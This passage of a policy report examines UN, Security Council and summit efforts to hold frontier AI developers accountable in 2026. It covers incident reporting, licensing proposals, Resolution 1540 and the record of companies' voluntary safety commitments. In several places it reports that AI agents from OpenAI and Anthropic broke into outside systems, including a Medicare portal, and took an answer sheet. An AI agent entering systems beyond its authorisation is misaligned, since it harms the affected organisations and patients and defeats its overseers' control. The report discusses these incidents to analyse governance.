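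The Global Dialogue produced no negotiated text. When a reporter asked whether there would be a joint statement, Egriselda López of El Salvador, one of the co-chairs, referred to the co-chairs' summary and to the common understandings that governments are due to agree in 2027, according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The resolution had set the Dialogue up this way. No one has to sign a summary, and two days would have been very little time for so many delegations to negotiate anything else. The co-chairs also opened an online "AI Partnership Hub", where governments and organisations can list projects they already run.

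One discussion on the agenda covered accountability, human rights, transparency and human oversight. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs identified, and accountability is not among them. The four are that AI holds promise if countries weigh the opportunities against the risks, that gaps in computing power and skills need investment, that human rights, and especially children, need protection throughout an AI system's life, and that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of these includes a duty on developers, so a government could accept all four without changing how it treats AI companies.

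Civil society groups' joint assessment, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, praised the co-chairs' stewardship and welcomed the Dialogue as a beginning, but also asked for human rights due diligence and impact assessments along the whole AI supply chain. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, the groups wanted the summary to include red lines against mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design and AI that adds to chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The areas of convergence contain no prohibitions.

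In AFICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), business groups asked for policies to close gaps in infrastructure and skills and widen access to computing power and data. In one panel discussion, a speaker who works with AI start-ups warned that rules might be out of date by the time governments finish them, and said that founders tend to hear "governance" as a threat to slow them down. She still wanted common standards for evaluation and transparency.

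Other participants and observers were cautiously positive. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, called the meeting a rare opportunity while other avenues for international cooperation were shrinking. Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the discussion on safe and secure AI, argued in September that the roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists and now needs to be used (Finlay, 2026, *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*).

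The most concrete example of accountability at the opening press conference was of a national government acting outside the UN. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, recalled that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had let users create pictures of women and girls undressed. She said the feature was gone very soon after India objected, because a company that wants access to a market has to listen when the country threatens to close it. She added that governments did not need to wait for all 193 UN members to agree.

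### Bridgetown and the request for a framework within a year

In September, 135 world leaders raised AI at the General Assembly, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 delegates from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society attended.

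At the closing press conference, Guterres asked governments to start talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot carry these out alone. He wanted member states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also said that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another.

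This goes well beyond resolution 79/325. If governments agreed to it, independent oversight would supply the checking that the Panel and the Dialogue lack. But Guterres did not say whether the framework should be a treaty or soft law, or who would carry out the oversight. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework.

The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, has a different emphasis, urging governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of processors that would give every country a basic level of computing power, and backed an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Better local testing would help a country's regulators know what to ask a developer,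 but it would not oblige the developer to answer.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a frontier developer should have to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the developer's models in an emergency. She wanted the right to switch off a model to be a condition of sale. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued similarly by video that access to markets should depend on accepting security principles that France was promoting. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer could leave its market with little loss, and Mottley's condition would need support from larger buyers.

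### Human rights standards for companies

The UN has one set of standards addressed to companies themselves, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, and victims need access to a remedy. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles without a vote in 2011, when both the United States and China were members. The principles are soft law, and they use the word "responsibility" for companies because governments did not want to create a legal duty.

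A company is supposed to carry out human rights due diligence, which means identifying how its work could harm people's rights, acting on what it finds, tracking whether the action worked and telling outsiders about it. If it has caused or contributed to harm, it should help repair the damage. A developer about to give a research agent access to the internet would have to consider whose systems the agent might enter and what private information they hold, then restrict the agent, log its actions and warn anyone affected. OpenAI's delay of several weeks in telling Australia would be hard to reconcile with the last step, even if no patient's data was involved.

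At the Geneva Dialogue, one panellist named the Guiding Principles and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies as the shared standard that AI governance needs, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The UN human rights office's B-Tech project applies the principles to technology companies. On 8 July it helped launch new work on building due diligence into the design of AI products, as described in the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). That could give engineers something more usable than a list of rights, though companies can still decide whether to use it.

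The principles do offer some ways to question a company. Independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council can send it a letter of allegations, which the UN later publishes with any reply. Under the OECD guidelines, each participating government runs an office that hears complaints about companies and offers mediation. A foreigner could file a complaint against an American developer with the US office, but the company can decline to take part. China does not participate in the OECD system.

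National law can make the principles enforceable. France made due diligence a legal duty for its largest companies in 2017, and the European Union followed in 2024 with a directive that it has since narrowed. An attempt to do the same worldwide has stalled. In 2014 the Human Rights Council voted by 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to begin work on a binding treaty on business and human rights. China voted in favour, while the United States and the EU states on the Council voted against. Negotiators have met every year since without agreeing on a text. The drafts would bind only states, which would then have to regulate their companies.

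UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), adopted by all 193 member states, is broader and softer. It calls for ethical impact assessments, opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and says that responsibility must always rest with people or legal entities, never with the AI system. UNESCO's constitution requires member states to put a recommendation before their national authorities and to report on what they have done, but companies have no such duty. The United States was outside UNESCO in 2021, rejoined in 2023 and has given notice that it will leave again at the end of December 2026.

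On 14 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote to states and AI developers. Writing directly to developers fits the Guiding Principles, under which a company is not excused because its government asked nothing of it. His office can publish findings and embarrass a company that ignores it, but it cannot make anyone reply.

### Whether the UN process is only talk

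The table puts the main UN arrangements to the five questions.

| | Whom does it bind? | What must developers disclose? | Who checks? | Who judges? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Nobody | Nothing | The Panel reviews existing research | Nobody | Nothing |
| Global Dialogue | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| Guiding Principles | Nobody in law, though companies have a responsibility | How they deal with human rights risks | Mostly the company itself | UN experts can criticise; courts can rule where national law allows | Bad publicity, or a penalty under national law |
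| UNESCO recommendation | States, which must report | Nothing | UNESCO reviews states' reports | Nobody | Nothing |

In July, one reporter asked the Panel's co-chairs what would stop their warnings from becoming another framework that nobody enforces. Another asked whether the process was happening in the wrong order, with talks starting after the technology had spread. López said in Geneva that many governments and organisations wanted more than speeches.

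Defenders of the process reply that rules need agreed facts and that everyone else will see a rule written by a few rich countries as a club's rule. Climate policy gives them some support, since the IPCC published its first report in 1990 and governments signed a climate convention two years later. Shared evidence can also have unintended legal effects. A state's duty to prevent harm abroad depends partly on what it knew or should have known, and on 1 July 2026 every government received a report saying that nobody outside the companies verifies the safety thresholds of frontier models. At the launch, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know," a statement that a lawyer could quote in a claim against a host state.

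The argument that rules need shared evidence has a weak point, however, because the Panel can only assemble what others have published, and the most important facts about frontier models are in company records. The Assembly did not give the Panel access to those records, and perhaps could not have done so without losing the consensus of August 2025. The UN's scientists therefore depend on the same company goodwill that they warn governments against relying on.

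Universal membership has a similar limit. Nearly every large market outside the United States was among the 117 votes for the Panel, but a UN vote does not change the conditions of sale in any of them. The votes would matter more if those governments wrote the same requirements into their own laws, so that a developer could not play one market off against another. To do that, they would need a text precise enough to copy. The phrase "common approaches to testing" leaves legislators to decide which tests to require, on which models, and with what access.

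Governments can write such a text before the second Dialogue, which meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, were appointed in October and have to find common understandings among countries that include both host states. A shared duty to report serious incidents, with some right for outsiders to see the records, would be modest by the standards of aviation or medicine, but it would be the first requirement in the UN process that a developer could breach.

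## The UN Security Council and frontier AI

The Security Council is the only UN body that can give orders to governments; the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue cannot. Under the Charter, all member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and this duty overrides their other treaties. If the Council decided that every country must license frontier developers, every country would immediately have a legal duty to do so, without ratifying anything, including countries that had no vote.

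### How the Council makes a binding decision

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the Charter. To use them, it must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has applied the phrase well beyond military threats between states, including to international terrorism in 2001 and the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in 2014. The Council could legally find that an AI system, or someone's misuse of one, threatens the peace.

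After such a finding, the Council can order states to cut trade, freeze assets or interrupt communications, and it can authorise force if those measures are not enough. Its sanctions lists name companies, including several North Korean trading firms, and every state must freeze any assets those firms hold on its territory. Listing is the harshest measure a UN body can take against a company, although national governments and banks have to carry it out.

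A binding decision needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. An abstention does not count as a veto. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate each veto, and the member that cast it is expected to explain its vote, but the Assembly cannot overturn the result.

The veto does not apply to procedural questions, so a permanent member cannot keep a subject off the agenda on its own. A state involved in a dispute is supposed to abstain when the Council only recommends a way to settle it. In 1947 Britain abstained when the Council recommended that Britain and Albania take the Corfu Channel case to the International Court of Justice. Australia could in principle complain to the Council about an American company's AI agent in the same way, but members now seldom observe the abstention rule, and Australia would get a recommendation at best.

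The United States and China host nearly all frontier developers, and each has a veto on the Council. So do Britain and France, where Europe's best-known laboratories, Google DeepMind and Mistral, are based. The Council therefore cannot impose anything on a leading AI company against the wishes of its host state. It could act against a developer that moved to a small country to escape regulation, if no permanent member protected it.

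### The Council's AI meetings

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Russia doubted that the subject belonged in the Council. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that governments should not leave AI development solely to private companies.

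The United States convened the second formal meeting, in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea held an open debate on 24 September 2025. Much of that debate concerned weapons and warfare, but some speakers raised the power of the developers. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a global framework to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies" holding so much power over everyone else, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. The United States had changed its view under a new administration, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for a consensus on global governance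 to make sure AI is "for good and for all", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).

The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a joint statement on AI and international security that Slovenia issued on 31 December 2025 with the support of France, Denmark and Greece. The Council's other eleven members did not join.

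On 23 September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France held the Council's monthly rotating presidency, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. The speakers from outside government were Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, and the chief executives of three AI companies, none of them Chinese: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

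Altman told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models. He also wanted fast, accurate incident reporting, and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators could warn one another of new threats.

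Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He said states would also need systems to assess frontier models and check whether others were keeping their commitments. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying governments of incidents that matter to global security.

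Bengio asked for a shared definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting mechanism, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for licensing frontier AI, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Licensing would add the most to accountability, because a regulator can refuse or withdraw a licence. Altman's and Amodei's proposals cover disclosure and checking, but as reported they include no penalty for a company that fails a test or hides an incident. Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, had been the victim in July, suggested making it mandatory to share full agent traces, the complete logs of what an agent did. This would have given Hugging Face and Australia the records they had to wait for.

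Barrot wrote afterwards that he had decided to summon ("convoquer") the executives, but the Council's rules only let it invite people to supply information, and it cannot punish someone who declines. Altman came in person, and Amodei and Delangue took part by video. The Council briefly resembled a forum as Bovens defines it, since the companies publicly accounted for themselves to governments. But the companies prepared their own statements, and no one could demand documents to compare with those statements.

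### Whether frontier AI is the Council's business

France gave two reasons for bringing frontier AI to the Council. One is that frontier models make dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explains. This is the easier argument to make because the Council already treats the spread of biological and chemical weapons as a threat to the peace.

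Barrot's other reason was that AI systems can act outside the limits their designers set. In an essay published by Puel (2026), in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle*, he noted that the summer's incidents occurred after both companies had promised to secure their models better, and said it would be naive to assume that governments had heard about every incident. This argument is newer and harder to apply. Stealing an answer sheet does not threaten international peace, so the Council would have to act on what a more capable agent might do later. It can, because the Charter covers threats to the peace as well as breaches of it, but members would have to agree on the forecast.

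Kratsios warned against letting talks between countries "drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reported. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for solidarity and cooperation, with equal weight on development and security, so that AI benefits humanity. Shang and Tan (2026) reported his remarks for China's state news agency in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. That is a real difference from the United States, but China gives up little by supporting oversight in general while it has a veto, and Fu's statement as reported named no duty for Chinese developers. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls and said talks should be between governments.

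The meeting was a briefing, where members can make statements, and like all the Council's AI meetings so far, it produced no resolution. Barrot called the meeting the first step in an effort that will take time but is irreversible.

### The US case against global governance

Part of the US case is that American AI policy should be made by officials who answer to Congress and voters, whereas an international regulator would answer to no electorate. If the Council were the regulator, Russia or China could block any change to the rules for American companies. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised the 2025 speech's message that the UN would not dictate American policy.

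Kratsios also warned in 2025 that broad overregulation encourages centralisation and raises the danger that governments will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". The worry is reasonable, because an institution strong enough to control the world's most capable AI systems would be extremely valuable to whoever captured it, and nobody would be left outside it to resist.

In 2026 a US official argued that rapid progress does not justify a pause or new global structures. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reports that he rejected any "globalist" system for controlling superintelligence and wanted countries to build their own capacity to understand and use the technology. In June another US official, Jacob Helberg, had recommended partnerships among free-market economies to achieve "innovation sovereignty", meaning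 the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Even supporters of the UN accept some of the practical objections. The Stimson Center points out that the Council's permanent membership dates from 1945 and that many UN procedures come from the age of the telegram.

A defender of the US position could add that a global rule would not bind everyone equally in practice. Investigative journalists, whistle-blowers or hostile lawyers would probably expose a breach by an American developer, but a secret Chinese programme would be much harder to detect. A treaty that nobody can verify would therefore slow down the side that obeys it.

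The argument from democracy is persuasive for Americans but much weaker for everyone else. Australians did not elect the officials who oversee OpenAI, nor did anyone else outside the United States whose systems an AI agent could enter. National control also cannot protect Americans from a dangerous model trained abroad. Bengio told the Council that no member could contain the threat alone, and this applies to the United States as well as to small countries like Barbados.

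*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Xi Jinping's position with President Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is". However, isolation does not make a government wrong, and a permanent member of the Security Council can use its veto without support from other countries. A better reply to Trump is that the United States made a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents in the same week as the meeting, so it does not object to every international commitment.

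In Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026), Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that rules should be national wherever national rules are enough, and that the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as monitoring incidents. This compromise would leave licensing and penalties with host states, and Kratsios's warning about centralised power would be a weak argument against an incident register. The compromise would not answer the objection about verification. Bengio told the Council in 2025 that countries need better software and hardware for checking one another's AI, because they may not trust each other. Until they have these tools, the difficulty of verification is the strongest part of the US case against a binding limit on development, though not against a duty to report.

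Tony Oweke, who helped secure the creation of the UN's two AI bodies as an adviser to Kenya's mission, told Stokel-Walker that anything beyond talks depends on winning over the US government, which he called "an extremely uphill task". He also criticised the companies, which have urged governments to act together on AI safety but have mostly stayed away from the UN's discussions.

### Resolution 1540

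The Council has previously ordered every state to regulate private conduct. In early 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad. His network had supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea through private firms in several countries, and some of what the firms did was legal where they did it. Existing treaties dealt mainly with states. Negotiating a new one would have taken years, and the countries with the weakest laws could have stayed out.

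The United States proposed a Council resolution instead. The five permanent members negotiated the text among themselves for months before sharing it with the elected members, and on 28 April 2004 the Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously under Chapter VII. It declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to the peace and gave all states three duties:

- They must not support private actors that try to obtain such weapons or the means to deliver them.
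- They must adopt and enforce laws that forbid private actors to make, acquire, transport or use them, or to assist or finance an attempt.
- They must keep account of dangerous materials, secure them, and control their borders and exports, with penalties for violations.

A committee of all fifteen Council members, helped by a small group of experts, asked each state for a first report within six months and records each country's laws in a standard table that shows where the gaps are. It also connects states that need help drafting a law or training customs officers with others that can provide it. It visits a country only when that country invites it, and it does not investigate or prosecute violations. Its mandate runs until 2032, and the Council still holds briefings on its work. At one in March 2026, China called for multilateral cooperation (Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation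 on non-proliferation* (2026)).

Most states missed the six-month deadline for reporting on Resolution 1540, but more than 180 have since filed at least a first report, and many have passed new laws. The 1540 Committee's reviews show steady progress with large gaps, especially on biological materials and means of delivery. The committee also has little way of finding out whether the laws listed in its table are enforced. The Council has not sanctioned any state merely for failing to carry out the resolution.

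Several governments objected that in Resolution 1540 the Council was acting as a legislature, using emergency powers meant for particular crises to write general, permanent law for the whole world. India, which had no seat on the Council, complained that it was taking over treaty-making. Pakistan, which had a seat, made a similar objection but voted in favour after sponsors gave assurances about the text. The objection is serious because a state can refuse to join a treaty it has negotiated, whereas the resolution allowed 15 governments to bind 176 others, and five of the 15 could veto any rule they disliked for themselves. In its defence, the Council acted unanimously after an open debate and left each state to write its own law.

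### What a similar resolution could do to an AI company

A Security Council resolution could require every state to license the training of frontier models, protect model weights from theft and make developers report serious incidents. Its main advantage would be that it would bind every state, so a developer could not avoid the rules by moving to another country. A government under pressure from a large company could also reply that international law left it no choice.

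Resolution 1540 already covers part of what Amodei proposed. It requires every state to have a law against private actors trying to make biological weapons, including those who use a frontier model to do so. It does not clearly require anything of a developer whose model helped without the company's knowledge.

A Security Council resolution on frontier AI would need to do more than copy the text of Resolution 1540. That resolution targets conduct that hardly any legitimate business engages in, so a state can forbid it outright. Training a frontier model is legal and profitable, so the Council would have to specify which safeguards are good enough. Resolution 1540 also defines a "non-State actor" as one not acting under the lawful authority of a state. A developer with a government licence could argue that this definition excludes it, so a resolution on AI would have to cover licensed companies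 explicitly.

| | Resolution 1540 | A similar resolution on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | States, which must legislate for private actors | States, which would have to legislate for developers |
| What must they disclose? | States report their laws and controls | States would report their laws; developers would report incidents to national regulators |
| Who checks? | A committee reads the reports | A committee would read the reports; only regulators could inspect companies |
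| Who judges? | National courts judge private offenders | National regulators and courts would judge developers |
| What follows a breach? | Penalties under national law; Council action against a state, subject to the veto | The same |

The resolution alone would not be enough to fine OpenAI or gain access to its servers. If Congress passed no law to implement it, the United States would be in breach, but the company would not. American courts would be unlikely to enforce the resolution. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that private plaintiffs could not enforce a Council resolution on Namibia because it gave them no rights under US law.

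The Council can go further and send inspectors. In 1991 it ordered Iraq to admit UN inspectors to any site they chose, so they could find and destroy its chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had just lost a war and had no veto. Neither host state would accept such inspectors in its data centres.

The United States would almost certainly veto a resolution on frontier developers today, and Russia might too, judging by its statement. The United States seems more likely to support a narrower resolution on terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, since it proposed Resolution 1540 for much the same purpose after the exposure of one network frightened governments. Such a resolution might require states to secure dangerous models and report thefts, but it would probably do less about the actions of companies' own agents, which were the problem in 2026.

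### Autonomous weapons and the 2026 deadline

The UN has tried for longer to write a treaty on one use of AI, autonomous weapons. These weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates them. States began discussing them in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts took over in 2017 and in 2019 agreed on eleven non-binding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons.

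In 2023 Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. It would ban weapons that operate without human control and regulate other autonomous weapons. He repeated the request to the Council in September 2025, with a deadline of "next year", according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

In 2026, the experts in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons were still working on elements of a possible instrument, and their mandate left open whether it would be binding. They had a detailed draft on what to prohibit and what to regulate, to put before a review conference in November, but states still had no treaty to sign by early December. The talks work by consensus, so one military power can block them. More than 150 states supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in late 2025, but the United States and Russia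 were among the few that voted against it. A separate UN discussion of military AI had only reached "informal exchanges" in June 2026, when China's disarmament ambassador called the military use of AI an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

Weapons are unusually hard to regulate because governments would be limiting their own armies. Rules for commercial developers would restrict governments less. But the weapons talks had a narrower topic, years of preparation and a large majority in favour, and still missed the deadline. Guterres gave governments three years for that treaty. He gave them only one for the AI safety framework he requested in Bridgetown, as Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026) reported. Governments could have shared voluntary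 standards ready in a year, but almost certainly not a treaty.

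## Summit declarations and voluntary company commitments

Since 2023, governments have held a series of AI summits outside the UN and used them to collect pledges from companies, which do not sign treaties. Developers promised to test their models, publish their safety rules and hold back any model they could not make safe enough.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, the organisers also wanted a place for companies to present and improve their safety frameworks. These are documents in which a developer explains how it looks for dangerous abilities in its models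 and what it will do if it finds them.

The promises became specific at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined later. The eventual twenty included every large American developer and three Chinese ones, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to:

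- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain how it chose them;
- describe in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model at all if it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds;
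- publish a safety framework covering all this before the next summit, due in France in February 2025.

The promise in the Seoul commitments not to deploy a dangerous model is strong, but each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. A company should give "trusted actors", including the government of its host state, details that are too sensitive to publish. The text does not name other governments as trusted actors. The signatories also promised only to "work toward information sharing", so OpenAI did not break the commitments by not informing Australia for 84 days.

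Governments could have fixed the problem of companies choosing their own risk thresholds by setting shared ones. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds for frontier AI, including the point at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. More than two years later, they have not agreed on any.

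### Whether the companies kept their promises

The Seoul commitments changed what companies publish. Before the summit only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks, and by late 2025 twelve companies did. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty signatories had published no framework, including all three Chinese signatories. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also name Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi as signatories without one, and note that Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed.

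Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each score ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on how fully the framework covered the criterion. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company could score 54% by adopting the best practice already used by its peers on every criterion.

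The scores measure companies against a benchmark that the researchers call aspirational. It includes many things the Seoul commitments never required, so an 18% score does not mean that a company kept 18% of its promises. The results on individual criteria are more informative. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which is a major part of the Seoul commitments. Most companies used vague phrases like "may consider" to describe when they would take drastic steps such as pausing development. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Scores were higher for having a defined procedure for deciding whether to release a model, with ten of the twelve frameworks scoring at least 50%.

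The study assesses companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct. It rated OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks highest, but in 2026 agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems. Stelling and colleagues had found that measures against loss of control were badly underdeveloped across the industry, and were often little more than plans for research. Rankings also depend on what a study measures. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave them nearly equal scores. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

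Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke an earlier set of pledges, collected by the Biden administration from 2023 onwards, into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had hired outsiders to attack its models. They then searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 signatories had done these things. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024.

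The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. Some of those zeros may be unfair, because Wang and colleagues counted a practice only if the company had published evidence of it, and companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret. Several of the eleven also hardly develop models. But the White House set up no way to monitor the pledges, so the public cannot tell a company with secret precautions from one with none.

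Some alleged breaches are more specific. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter that August accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them and had labelled the first release experimental. OpenAI published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, so a company can avoid them by deciding that its new model does not qualify.

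A company can also change its promise. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection.

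Anthropic's change drew the most criticism because its promise had been the strongest. The company had pledged not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards against catastrophic harm, and it replaced that policy in February 2026. *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand*, a newsletter from the French AI safety group CeSIA, described this as a break with Anthropic's flagship commitment. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace of development. That may well be true, but it is also a good argument against relying on promises each company makes separately. The Seoul text allows companies to revise their approach if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did. The new policy is harder to reconcile with the commitment not to develop a model whose risks cannot be kept below the thresholds.

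### Paris, New Delhi and Évian

Companies' safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025, but by then the hosts had other priorities. France renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and "action" meant adoption, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. RUSI reports that companies presented their frameworks in hotels around Paris because the main programme had no room for them. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

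The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reported that 58 countries supported the final statement. The statement's passage on governance, in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, calls for "a global reflection integrating inter alia questions of safety" and several other subjects. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain wanted more clarity on global governance and national security. The US government explained less, and observers suspected that it disliked the language on diversity and inclusion.

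India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and organised it around seven themes called "chakras", one of which was safe and trusted AI. More than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration, which relied on voluntary cooperation. Developers also made new pledges, but these concerned sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. CeSIA, which helped run a workshop on international red lines alongside the summit, summed up the event in the headline *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraints for AI").

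At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, leaders had a working lunch with technology executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the talks covered incident sharing, supply chains and infrastructure. The AI commitments in the leaders' declarations mostly concerned children, such as having chatbots adapt their language to a child's age. On 18 June, the day after the summit closed, an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal.

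### The Hiroshima code and the OECD reports

In October 2023, under Japan's presidency, G7 leaders had already endorsed eleven guiding principles and a longer code of conduct for developers, together known as the Hiroshima process. Under the principles, as published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, developers should test their systems inside and outside the company, publish a transparency report for each significant new release, and work towards reporting incidents to governments and other companies. The text contains many qualifications, such as "where appropriate", and no penalties.

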